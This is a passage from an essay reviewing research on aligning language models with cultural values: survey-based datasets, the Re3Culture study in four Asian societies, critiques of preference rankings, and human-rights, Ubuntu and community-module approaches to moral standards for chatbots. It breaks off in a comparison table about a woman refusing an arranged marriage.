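The surveys reach people whom online studies often miss. They typically interview at least 1,200 people per country, in widely spoken local languages, and use samples designed to represent the whole nation. PRISM's participants included nine people from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe, and Community Alignment's Indian raters were mostly graduates. PLURAL includes an Indian man over sixty who did not finish primary school and would be unlikely to join an online study in English.

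Survey respondents also have no employer to please and do not have to choose between answers that chatbots wrote. The questionnaires have gone through decades of revision, and other researchers can search the open records for the problems described here. Most of those problems affect comparisons between countries much more than comparisons within them. As Heine and colleagues point out, rating scales work best among people who share the same standards.

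A developer could therefore trust PLURAL's evidence that Indians disagree with one another more than a ranking of India against Japan. But 100 people per country is a small sample for measuring that disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues chose the number because it reproduced each country's mix of sex, age and education, which does not guarantee precise figures for opinions. If 30% of Indians hold a view, a random sample of 100 will usually give a figure between 21% and 39%. The full survey has at least 1,000 respondents in nearly every country, so the main obstacle to a larger version is the cost of generating the text.

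In the training data, the Indian man asks, as a rice farmer in a drought, whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. The preferred answer is that he should, for the sake of his neighbours and future generations. In the next round of the survey, interviewers could read both pieces of advice aloud to farmers like him and ask which they would follow, and why.

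## Asking for values and reasons directly: a study in four Asian societies

Several of the projects described so far asked people to explain their choices only after they had judged a language model's answers. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) instead asked people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values at stake in a concrete case and then write the answer themselves. The team, led from Microsoft Research Asia, calls the resulting dataset Re3Culture.

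The paper's abstract reports more than 700 participants. Its detailed breakdown lists 924 people who filled in questionnaires about their values, and its averages imply that only about 500 of them went on to the concrete cases. They made 6,402 situated judgments, which are judgments about a particular case rather than ratings of an abstract value such as tradition.

### Choosing a case and ranking its values

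A participant first picks one of 15 broad topics, such as family and kinship, and a narrower one within it, such as the duties of family members. She writes three to five rules for how people in her culture ought to behave on that topic and ranks them by importance. She then chooses a question from a prepared collection and rates how important its values are in her culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and whether people really face it. If any rating is below 4, she must choose another question.

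Next she sees a menu of up to about a dozen values. She selects the relevant ones, adds any that are missing, and ranks them. She then writes an answer that follows her ranking and lists responses to avoid. For the question about the cousin's school fees, she could rank caring for dependents above long-term financial security and advise the user to consult an aunt, which neither answer A nor answer B suggests.

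AI models still shaped much of what participants saw. The researchers gathered questions from chat logs and existing datasets, and used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to discard those that didn't call for a value judgment. Several models then answered each remaining question in the role of people from the participant's culture and from six others. The researchers kept a question only if these role-played answers differed enough in their values and in their conclusions or justifications. This is a reasonable way to find questions on which cultures may differ, but it would drop a question that divides Koreans from Japanese if the role-played answers didn't reflect that division. Because the questions were selected for cultural differences, researchers can't use them to estimate how often culture matters in ordinary chatbot conversations.

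The menus came from the same kind of role-play. The researchers had models answer as 22 cultural identities or from their default perspective, then grouped more than 544,000 mentions of principles in the answers into 396 values. "Maintaining social harmony and stability" appeared more than twice as often as any other value. The researchers wanted every value to apply across many situations, so they preferred "respecting people's choices about their own life" to "letting the couple decide their own wedding".

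General wording makes cases easier to compare, but many obligations are to particular people. A man may believe he owes money to one cousin because that cousin's father once paid the man's school fees. The nearest item on the menu might be "sharing burdens and benefits fairly", which leaves out who helped whom. He could write in his own value, but picking one from the menu would be quicker.

### Speaking for oneself and for the community

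Participants judged each case twice, first describing what their community expects and then giving their own view. One Singaporean considered whether a person should stay in the background. Answering for the community, the participant ranked modesty first and wrote that people should not choose to stay in the background but should remain humble about their successes. In the personal answer, the participant ranked rewarding competence first, left out modesty, and wrote that nobody should be forced to stay in the background.

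Many value studies don't make clear whether they are collecting people's own views or their beliefs about what the community expects, and the difference can change what a model learns. Suppose 60 of 100 adults in a town privately think a daughter may move abroad while her parents grow old, but 90 of the 100 believe their neighbours would condemn her. A chatbot will learn to support her move if its developer asks for personal views, but to discourage her if the developer asks what the community expects. Both kinds of information could help her, since she may have to face the neighbours' disapproval even if most of them privately sympathise.

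Yao and colleagues warn that people's reports about their community may favour highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what individuals want. They found that participants' personal and community profiles were similar but not identical. In the written cases, the study's rules may have enlarged the gap. Reviewers flagged participants whose two versions were very similar in 60% or more of their cases, and required changes if the figure was above 80%. A participant who shared her community's values would have had to look for differences. The rule did not apply to the questionnaires, where the two viewpoints also differed.

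Reviewers also sent back community answers that they considered stereotyped or typical of only a very small minority. They never rewrote an answer, and they accepted unusual views that an identifiable group held. But local annotation companies recruited and paid the participants, so they had some reason to describe the mainstream as a reviewer would see it. Reviewers did not send back personal answers on these grounds, so those answers are probably better evidence of how much people differ.

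### The same verdict for different reasons

One participant from Singapore and one from China both thought that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean wanted information to be accurate and people to be able to verify it. The Chinese participant emphasised the harm misinformation does to society and the need to maintain public safety and order. A preference comparison would probably have recorded the same choice for both.

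Their reasons could lead them to disagree about other stories. If each cared only about the reason they gave, their verdicts would be:

| Story | Someone concerned with accuracy | Someone concerned with public order |
|---|---|---|
| False and alarming | Hold the company responsible | Hold the company responsible |
| False but harmless | Hold the company responsible | Leave it alone |
| True but alarming | Leave it alone | Hold the company responsible |

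A model trained only on stories of the first kind could not determine which rule to follow in the other two. This is a good argument for collecting reasons, but the example is weak evidence about Singapore or China because it involves only one person from each. Yao and colleagues found it by searching for pairs of answers with similar conclusions and dissimilar values. The search shows that such pairs exist, but measuring how common they are would require counting all the pairs with similar conclusions.

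To test whether the values people ranked had guided their answers, Yao and colleagues had a language model compare the two. It rated 95.3% of answers as consistent with the chosen values. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values and left the answer unchanged, that figure fell to 84.5%, and the share of answers rated as clearly reflecting the order of the values fell from 34.9% to 12.5%. The order therefore carries some information, but most answers did not clearly show which value had mattered more.

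The 95.3% is less impressive than it looks because the instructions told participants to write an answer guided by their ranking, and reviewers sent back answers that didn't follow it. A participant who immediately decided that the user should pay the cousin's fees might have picked respectable values to fit that conclusion, then written an answer to match. She would have passed the test even if the values had played no part in her decision.

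### What a general questionnaire misses

Participants also completed a 21-item questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. It measures ten broad values, including security, conformity, benevolence and self-direction (choosing one's own thoughts and actions). A language model took the values each person had ranked in a concrete case and sorted them into the same ten categories. For each pair of values, Yao and colleagues then checked whether the person's questionnaire answers gave the same order as their ranking in the case.

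Suppose a woman's questionnaire ranks security first, benevolence second and self-direction third, but on the school-fees question she ranks benevolence first, security second and self-direction third. Her questionnaire ordered two of the three pairs correctly. Across the participants, the questionnaires ordered about 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A questionnaire from someone with very different answers did even worse, so the questionnaires do seem to measure something real.

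People's priorities also changed with the subject. On questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity had an average weight of 0.201 and self-direction 0.153. On questions about personal life choices, conformity fell to 0.115 and self-direction rose to 0.361. Someone can consistently believe that citizens should obey the law and that people should choose their own careers.

Measurement problems probably explain part of the mismatch between questionnaires and cases. The questionnaire has only two or three items for each value, and the model that sorted the values into ten categories must have made some mistakes. The menus varied from question to question, so a person who cared most about tradition could not easily rank it first when it wasn't listed. Some mismatch would appear even if everyone's values were perfectly stable, because safety is more relevant to a question about vaccination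 than to one about wedding guests.

Even allowing for all this, 53% is a poor basis for advising anyone. This is a concern for developers who generate advice from survey answers, as PLURAL does, though less so when the survey questions are about specific matters. A person's answer about joining an unofficial strike should predict her advice about strikes better than her score for security.

People in all four societies chose similar topics, with family, education, work and personal life choices among the most popular. Chinese participants chose family questions 1.3 percentage points more often than the four-country average, and Singaporeans chose religious ones 2.1 points more often. The rules may have hidden larger differences, because participants had to choose a new narrow topic each time. Someone who thought her culture was distinctive only in how it treats elderly parents could say so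 once or twice before having to write about something else.

### Differences within and between countries

Yao and colleagues also used the Schwartz questionnaire to compare groups of people. The average difference was 0.354 between countries and 0.306 between demographic groups within a country, such as men and women, age groups, regions of China and ethnic groups in Singapore. If these figures are right, a developer who recruited only young people in Tokyo could misrepresent Japan almost as badly as one who recruited in Seoul. Question screening cannot explain this result, because everyone answered the same questionnaire.

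The small size of some groups may explain part of it. If scores for a value have a standard deviation of one point, two random groups of 30 people from the same population will differ by about 0.2 points on average by chance, and two groups of 200 by about 0.08. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups differed from the full sample more than random subsets did. But it probably raises the figure for groups within a country more than the figure for whole countries.

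The reference-group effect could distort the comparison in the same direction, because countries look more alike than they are when people judge themselves against their compatriots. The differences between countries, relative to those within them, may therefore be larger than the two figures show.

The researchers also tested whether models could stand in for people. They had models complete the exercise with no role, as members of a culture, and as members with a particular age, gender and background. Some of the models had been trained by others on cultural data. Assigning a role brought the results closer to the human ones, but random subsets of real participants were closer still. The simulated people's answers varied less than those of real people. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were also closer to what participants said about their community than to what they said about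 themselves.

That last result fits the idea that models learn the public image of a culture. Participants describing their community may have drawn on the same image, so the match doesn't show that the models described the community accurately. The models also came closer to people aged 18 to 44 than to older people, and closer to Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian residents than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. Averages for a very small group are unreliable, which would make almost any imitation look less accurate. Still, the flattening is a problem for Re3Culture, because the same kind of role-play produced its menus and screened its questions.

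The human sample has limits too. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with language models, and the researchers aimed to include many kinds of people rather than match each national population. No more than three people in a country answered the same question, which is too few to measure how opinion in South Korea, for example, divides on any one question. China, Japan and South Korea also share a Confucian inheritance. A study that included Ghana, Jordan or Bolivia might find much larger differences between countries, or different obligations altogether.

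### What PRISM participants gave as their reasons

Yao and colleagues also went back to PRISM, whose participants had rated answers from a range of chatbots and commented on them in their own words. They took the conversations about values or controversial subjects and had a language model sort the reasons in the comments. Some comments gave more than one:

| Reason | Share of comments |
|---|---|
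| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

So even on moral or political subjects, people mostly explained their preferences by the general quality of the answers. A rater who dislikes the values in a clear, well-informed answer may well still prefer it to a muddled answer whose values she shares. A developer who reads her choice as a moral judgment would then wrongly conclude that she favors the values she dislikes.

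The 11.4% probably understates the influence of values, because people often leave their reasons unstated. A man who prefers the advice to send his cousin half the money might call it "helpful" because it lets him keep his relatives' trust, and the model sorting the comments would classify that as helpfulness. PRISM participants also rated a list of possible reasons, and comparing these ratings with their comments would show how often people had a reason they didn't mention.

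The answers may also have given people few values to disagree about. Zhang and colleagues had found that PRISM's chatbots tended to express similar values. Yao and colleagues estimated how much the values in the chosen and rejected answers differed, then divided the pairs into four equal groups by the size of that difference. People mentioned values in 5.7% of comments on the most similar pairs, 15.5% in the next group, 13.9% in the third, and 10.4% on the most different pairs.

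The figure nearly tripled between the first group and the second, so people did notice some differences. It later fell, though one would expect it to keep rising if values had driven most choices. The fall is hard to interpret because a language model estimated the values in each answer, and answers that differ greatly in values may also differ greatly in quality.

### Whether a ranking can record an obligation

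*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company could not solve these problems just by collecting better comparisons, with more varied answers of equal quality. The paper is about making both AI systems and institutions serve what people value, and it considers preference rankings the wrong kind of data for this.

A ranking records the order of a person's values but not the reasons for it. If someone puts her career before her family, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or her father insists on it. Rankings also make moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits because speech can threaten people's dignity. The groups could argue about these reasons and perhaps change their minds, but opposite rankings would give them no reasons to discuss.

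Edelman and colleagues also think that rankings misrepresent actions whose point is social. A person may bow because that is how people show respect where she lives. An economist can explain the bow by the satisfaction it gives her or by some later benefit she expects, but she may have bowed for neither reason. Someone may also decide what to do by asking what her role requires, or what would happen if everyone acted as she did, without first consulting her own wants.

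They concede that preference models can technically represent such behaviour, for example with preferences about other people's welfare or scores that depend on a person's role. But they object that these additions fit badly and leave out what the behaviour means.

### Scoring a promise

The concession matters, because a reward function, the rule that gives an AI system its score, does not have to look only at outcomes. It can score actions, and it can score a whole history of events. Suppose the user in the school-fees example has $2,000, and that a developer scores his decision like this:

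score = dollars saved/100 − 60 × (1 if he breaks a promise, otherwise 0)

If he never promised to help, saving the money scores 20 and paying the fees scores 0. If he did promise, saving scores 20 − 60 = −40, so paying is better. His bank balance after saving is the same in both cases, but the score also depends on what he said last year. As long as he can never save more than $5,000, which is worth 50 points, keeping the promise always scores higher, so it works as an absolute duty. If the sums were unlimited, the developer could use two scores and look at the second only when the first is tied. This would represent the never-switchers in Ghana and Kenya, who would not give up a child's life for any number of cash transfers.

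A score can therefore represent a duty, but it is harder for a developer to find out that the duty exists. The user's prompt doesn't mention a promise, so the reward model's score cannot reflect one. If one rater imagines a promise and another doesn't, they may choose differently, and the standard formula will treat the difference as noise.

Choices can reveal reasons if the cases vary in the right way. In the misinformation example, asking about harmless falsehoods and alarming truths would separate the person who cares about accuracy from the one who cares about order. But Edelman and colleagues point out that researchers could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so they need some idea of what people value before they can choose which ones to use. To find out whether someone has integrity, for instance, they would have to know that it shows in choices between telling the truth and being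 kind. A researcher who has never lived among people who keep track of school fees across generations may not think to vary who paid for whom.

Asking people for their reasons can help a designer find such cases, and the designer can then test those reasons against people's choices. If the Singaporean participant also wanted to penalise companies for true but alarming stories, accuracy could not have been the whole reason. Yao and colleagues took a step towards such a test. They found that people's priorities were most similar within the same culture and topic, and less similar across topics even within one culture. But this compares one ranking of values with another, so they would still need to check whether a person's ranking in one case predicts her answer in the next.

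The reply weakens Edelman and colleagues' point about meaning but doesn't refute it. A model rewarded for recommending a bow may have learned nothing about respect, and it could give bad advice to a user who cannot bend after a back operation. However, a language model has also been trained on a lot of text about what bowing means, so it may have learned the reason even though the score leaves it out. Developers could use cases like this one to test whether the model applies that knowledge after being trained on the score.

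### Asking what people pay attention to

As an alternative to rankings, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, somewhat as a grammar constrains sentences without deciding what anyone says. They don't think written principles are enough either, because a chatbot told to be helpful could either give a student the answers to a take-home exam or refuse so that he learns. Re3Culture's short labels have some of the same weakness, though each comes with a ranking and a written answer that show how one person applied it.

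Their main worked example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, one of the paper's authors, developed with colleagues. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people first said that ChatGPT should tell the girl not to do it because of the Bible. On reflection, they spoke about giving her a chance to consult trusted mentors with more life experience, or about helping her connect the decision with her own faith.

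Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another in that situation. The researchers draw these judgments as a network to find the values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is encouraging, but the method makes assumptions that people elsewhere may not share. It defines values as things people attend to for their own sake, and it filters out slogans and ideological statements. For some believers, though, "the Bible forbids it" is the reason, and asking about mentors and conscience replaces a command with something like counselling. The interviewer is also a language model, which may lead people towards the considerations that are easiest for it to discuss. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as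 still mostly theoretical. A trial in South Korea or Ghana could include a second set of interviews by local people, to see whether participants arrive at the same values without a chatbot.

Even after a perfect interview, developers would have to decide how a chatbot should use the answers. A father may explain, sincerely and after long reflection, that his daughter should marry the man he has chosen because children owe obedience to those who raised them. A developer who understood his reason would still have to decide whether a chatbot should help him persuade her.

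## Human rights as the standard, and moralities of duty

A developer needs a standard for how far a chatbot should help a father like this one. The standard could be what most people in his country think, or it could be the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Where the two conflict, making a model sound less Western might also make it more likely to endorse the mistreatment of women or minorities. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) report signs of this trade-off.

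### Five models and four charters

Zhou and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 66 countries between 2017 and 2022, to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. All are now several generations old. The researchers sampled each model's choices repeatedly and measured how closely they resembled the answers people gave in each country. They then checked whether the resemblance was greatest for WEIRD countries, testing each of the five letters separately. For "Educated", they ranked countries by average years of schooling and calculated the rank correlation between schooling and resemblance to the model, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

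All five models resembled people in democracies more than people elsewhere, with correlations from 0.30 for BLOOM and Qwen to 0.42 for GPT-3.5. The models differed more in how much they favoured Western countries.

The researchers gave GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM each answer along with the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and asked whether the answer violated any of them. They counted an answer as a violation if at least two of the three models flagged it. They repeated this with the human rights declaration of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and with the Arab and African human rights charters.

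| Model | Correlation with being Western | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That range fits a comparison with GPT-4 when answers are judged against the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD of the five models, did no better than Qwen. The published percentages differ by multiples of about 0.28 points, which suggests roughly 350 scored answers per model. If so, BLOOM had about 13 more violations than GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 and Qwen had nearly the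 same number.

Among the ten possible pairs of the five models, the less Western model had more violations under the Universal Declaration in eight. A pattern at least that strong would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The pattern disappears under the regional charters. The count is four out of ten under the ASEAN declaration and five under each of the Arab and African charters, as expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues name Llama 3 as the worst model on all three regional charters, but in their own figures GPT-3.5 did worse on the ASEAN declaration.

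### What counted as a violation

Some of the scored answers have little to do with anyone's values. One survey question is how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the respondent's country. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government. A Pakistani who gave the same answer would be scored the same way, though she may be complaining about the practice. Zhou and colleagues accept that many of the questions have little bearing on rights and propose a shorter set for future work.

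Holding a bad opinion does not violate anyone's rights in the ordinary sense. GPT-3.5 and Qwen agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family, which the judges treated as contrary to equal rights in marriage. But a husband who holds this view violates nobody's rights until he stops his wife from working, and the same declaration protects his freedom to hold it. The scoring measures disagreement with the ideals behind the declaration, which is worth knowing, but it does not measure harm.

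The link between WEIRD answers and rights also follows partly from the definitions. The ranking for "Democratic" comes from the political rights scores of Freedom House, an American organisation, and every model scored highest on this letter. A model that resembles people in countries with strong political rights will probably give answers that fit a declaration of political rights. Zhou and colleagues say democracy may explain the results better than wealth does, but they did not test the letters separately.

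To check the judges, two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand, and an expert on the declaration settled their disagreements. The judges matched the final verdict 91% of the time. But if about 14% of answers are violations, someone who never reported one would be right 86% of the time. The judges' 9% error rate was also larger than the differences between models that the researchers wanted to detect. Many of the errors were on answers the two researchers had disagreed about, such as not wanting drug addicts as neighbours.

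BLOOM's results might instead reflect a weak model choosing its answers partly at random. Such a model would resemble Western countries less and would agree about half the time that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. BLOOM and Qwen both called stealing property "somewhat justifiable", which looks more like error than like the morality of any particular place. The American models also gave objectionable answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is at all times, and Llama 3 agreed that the only acceptable religion is one's own.

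So the study gives little reason to think that cultural variety made these models worse. But the conflict it describes can arise in a model trained to match national opinion. When the survey asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A chatbot trained to reproduce Tajik answers would usually tell a woman in Dushanbe that a man is sometimes justified in beating his wife.

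### Rights as a floor

Someone who takes human rights as a minimum standard would say that the 23% is irrelevant to how the chatbot should answer her. Rights exist to protect people from what others around them are willing to accept, so a majority cannot override them, and surveying more people would not change the answer. Even a survey of wives alone might not settle the question, because people sometimes adapt their wishes to what they can get. On this view, local opinion may decide only the questions that human rights leave open.

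Using human rights as a minimum standard would leave many questions open. For each charter taken separately, the judges found no violation in at least 83% of each model's answers, including BLOOM's. Human rights don't determine whether a man should pay his cousin's school fees, so a developer could adapt that advice to Lagos or Ohio without departing from the declaration. The declaration also recognizes people's ties to others. Article 16 calls the family the natural and fundamental unit of society, and Article 29 says that everyone has duties to the community.

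Critics object to the standard's origins. In 1948, forty-eight states voted for the declaration, none voted against it and eight abstained. The supporters included countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Defenders can answer that the people who appeal to the declaration today have often been mistreated by their own governments or relatives, and that its history gives them no reason to give it up. Zhou and colleagues suggest building human rights into the written principles that some developers use to train models, though they expect this to resolve the tension only partly.

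A harder problem for using human rights as a floor is that people may accept the same right but understand it differently. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts with ties to ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh, New Zealand, Jamaica, France and the United States. They asked each expert to define privacy, fairness, transparency, bias and explainability. Many described privacy as something families or communities hold and negotiate together, whereas the law usually grants it to individuals. They described fairness as equitable access and representation. One participant from Ghana said that technology companies prefer to work with communities that already have smartphones, electricity and fast internet.

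These definitions may owe less to culture than they seem to. The interviewers asked people to define each value "based on your cultural context", which invites an answer that differs from the standard one, and no participant first gave a definition without that prompt. A farmer with a poor connection in rural Ohio might make the point about access as readily as one in Ghana. Oguine and colleagues found 62 suitable people and interviewed the 14 who agreed and kept the appointment. Most of the 14 were researchers or worked on AI, and no more than three came from any one country. The clearest statement about collective privacy is about extended families in Māori culture, but the paper credits it to a participant listed under Bangladesh.

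The researchers say that the experts do not represent their cultures, and they found no one who rejected privacy or fairness. But the interviews raise a question for anyone who wants to write a right into a model. If privacy belongs to the family, the family can keep outsiders away from its affairs, but it is unclear whether a daughter can keep anything from her father.

### Ubuntu and the capacity for community

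Moralities that start from relationships can be compatible with human rights. Ubuntu takes its name from a word for humanness in several southern African languages, and people often explain it with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who has long worked in South Africa, tried to derive human rights from it. In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa*, Metz (2011) responds to complaints that Ubuntu is too vague, neglects individual freedom, and suits small traditional societies better than modern ones.

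Metz bases his theory on relationships in which people identify with one another and show solidarity. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue projects together. They show solidarity when they care how the others' lives are going and act accordingly. A good family or village does both. Metz holds that human beings have dignity because they are capable of such relationships, whereas Immanuel Kant located dignity in the capacity for rational choice. On this view, violating someone's human rights shows grave disrespect for her capacity for community. A torturer, for example, treats his victim with extreme ill will and destroys any possibility of a shared life between them.

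Anthony Oyowe (2013) doubts that the argument works, contending in *Strange Bedfellows* that a theory whose most basic value is communal harmony cannot ground individual freedom. Suppose forty relatives want a woman to marry and she refuses. If harmony comes first, her refusal looks like the problem, and any right she has to refuse lasts only as long as respecting it preserves harmony.

The answer depends on what has to be respected. A theory that required people to produce as much harmony as possible could permit them to sacrifice the woman to please the forty. A theory that requires them to respect each person's capacity for community does not permit this, because she has that capacity as much as any of them, and their pleasure does not make up for treating her as if she lacked it. In his reply to Oyowe, Metz complains that Oyowe misread the theory so badly that he had not yet engaged with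 its central strategy. Lucy Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, questions whether any single value can support all human rights, and in what sense the theory is African.

Metz says he is constructing a theory informed by southern African beliefs and practices and, unlike an anthropologist, does not claim to report what a particular people believed. A developer could therefore use his theory as an argument about how to reason from relationships, but it would be a mistake to label its conclusions "what Africans think".

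Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), writing about AI in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, adopt Metz's account of persons and support replacing "respect for autonomy", a standard principle of medical ethics, with "respect for persons". Respect for autonomy gives each patient the right to decide about her own treatment. Respect for persons is meant to also take in her ties to other people, and to protect people who cannot reason well enough to choose. It does not settle what a doctor should do when the patient and her family want different things.

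### Duties in the African Charter

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African heads of state adopted in 1981, puts duties into law alongside rights. Article 27 gives every individual duties towards family, society, the state, other recognised communities and the international community. It also requires people to exercise their rights with due regard to the rights of others, collective security, morality and the common interest. Article 28 adds a duty to treat others with respect and without discrimination, and to promote tolerance.

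Article 29, the most specific, requires people to work for the cohesion of the family, to respect their parents at all times and to support them when they are in need. Its other duties include serving the national community, paying taxes, protecting the country's security and independence, and strengthening positive African cultural values in a spirit of tolerance, dialogue and consultation.

A father could quote the charter's line about respecting parents to a daughter who disagrees with him. However, Article 18 requires states to end discrimination against women, and a 2003 protocol requires the free and full consent of both parties to a marriage. Governments wrote all these texts, and it is unclear whether governments speak for their communities. Aid agencies never settled that question either. Still, the charter shows that lawmakers can set out strong family duties while keeping a woman's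 right to refuse a husband.

The duties could also have changed the models' results. The World Values Survey asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. An answer of "no" from a model would match the view of many people in rich countries but conflict with Article 29. Zhou and colleagues give only a total for each regional charter, so their figures do not show whether the judges ever marked a model down for being too individualistic.

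### A moral layer for each community

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, thinks a universal moral minimum repeats a colonial injustice. Colonial rulers replaced the moral traditions of the people they governed with their own, which they presented as simply rational. His paper *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI companies do the same when they train a model on one set of values and give others access only to the finished product. He calls this moral absolutism. He cites Anthropic as an example, because the written principles it used at the time to train its Claude models included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He is not reassured by words such as "helpful" and "harmless", because they don't specify who is helped or harmed.

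Varshney's alternative comes from Hindu thought, which distinguishes two kinds of dharma, or right conduct. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is common to everyone and includes telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* depends on a person's position, relationships and circumstances. A doctor who believes in honesty may lie to spare a patient a dangerous shock, and a soldier who believes in non-violence may kill on the battlefield. In Hindu tradition, people mostly learn such judgments through stories about particular fathers, sons, teachers and kings. Varshney wants models to learn from stories, images and rituals too, but admits that nobody yet knows how to extract values from them reliably.

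The technical part of the proposal relies on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way of adjusting a finished model. A language model contains large grids of numbers called weights. Suppose one grid, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin grids, A with 8 columns and B with 8 rows, so that the model uses

W + A × B

The product A × B is as large as W, but A and B together contain only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. A community could train such a module on its own material and publish it in an open library. A controller would then pick one or more modules for each conversation, based on the user and the topic. Varshney considers the low cost essential, because openness is of little use to people who cannot afford to train anything.

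A community might publish a module that tells women to obey. Varshney discusses the charge of relativism only briefly. He cites an argument that open models add negligible risk to what already exists, and adds that rejecting such paternalistic objections is part of decolonisation. He is franker about his own tradition, Hinduism. He reports that critics object to its history of caste oppression and its patriarchal legal texts, and that Hindu nationalists have used the language of decolonisation to justify attacks on Muslims. He replies that Hinduism can be separated from these things and is open to argument.

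The common layer does not guarantee a minimum of protection, because particular duties can make exceptions to common ones, as the examples of the doctor and the soldier show. Varshney adds that some particular duties have nothing to do with the common layer. Under the Universal Declaration, by contrast, a woman's station in life cannot cancel her right to refuse a husband. Under Varshney's scheme, her protection depends on which exceptions her community allows and on who in the community trained the module.

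### Managing disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reach a similar design through a different argument. Most of them are from Google DeepMind, but they stress that the views are their own. They reject an assumption they find in much writing on AI safety, that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's rule about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They see little sign that more education or discussion resolves deep moral disagreements, so they would plan for disagreement to last.

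Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through courts, conventions and habits of compromise, which work even among people who share few values. A legislature, for example, can pass laws even when its members disagree about nearly everything. So the researchers think a model should behave appropriately for its setting, since a joke may suit a comedy writer's assistant but not a technical support line. They want models to know more about their situation and keep adjusting to feedback, communities to shape the norms of the models they use, and many overlapping authorities to share control.

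Unlike Varshney, they leave some control with the original developer, who would maintain basic safety guardrails while others adapted the model. They also accept a few near-universal prohibitions, such as the one on war crimes, but regard these as practical rules that people built to protect coexistence and must keep defending. They answer the charge of relativism by saying that norms may vary, but the methods for settling disputes can still be studied rigorously.

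The paper reports no experiments, and its aim of preventing destructive conflict has a weakness within families. Leibo and colleagues observe that people often follow rules out of coercion, self-interest or habit while disagreeing in private. A household in which a daughter has learned not to argue may be very stable. To detect a problem there, a model would need a standard for what she is owed as well as a way to keep the peace. Their wish to spread power among many centres helps somewhat, since she could turn to a school, a court or an aunt.

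### A marriage the family wants

Suppose a 24-year-old woman writes to a chatbot: "My parents want me to marry the son of a family who supported us when my father was ill. He is kind, but I don't want to marry him. Should I refuse?"

If the developer treats human rights as a minimum, the chatbot should tell her that she may refuse. Article 16 requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so not wanting to marry is reason enough. The chatbot should also find out whether anyone is threatening her. But she asked whether she *should* refuse, and the declaration leaves her equally free to accept for her parents' sake. A chatbot that tells her it is her life and she must follow her heart goes well beyond human rights and gives one culture's advice about how to use them.

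Someone applying Metz's theory would begin with the people involved. Her family owes the other family something, but her parents might repay it in another way, and an aunt might be able to decline without humiliating anyone. Her own reluctance counts heavily, because a marriage that one person enters unwillingly is a poor start to a shared life. Her parents also owe her concern for how her life goes. On this view, she would be wrong to refuse by text message and never explain herself, though a believer in rights would say she was entitled to. It would be much worse for her parents to force her.

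Under Varshney's proposal, a daughter who asks a chatbot for guidance could get different answers depending on which module it uses. Elders in her town might have trained a module that tells her about dutiful daughters. Women from the same town might train another on the story of Savitri, who insists in the Mahābhārata on marrying the man she has chosen although her father urges her to pick someone else. The controller would have to choose a module based on her religion, her address and her position as a daughter. But she may be asking a chatbot because she no longer agrees with the people the controller would group her with.

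The answers differ most when her family puts pressure on her:

| If she refuses | Rights as a floor | Metz's Ubuntu | Community modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents will be disappointed | She may decide either way | She should decide in a way that cares for the relationship | Depends on the module |
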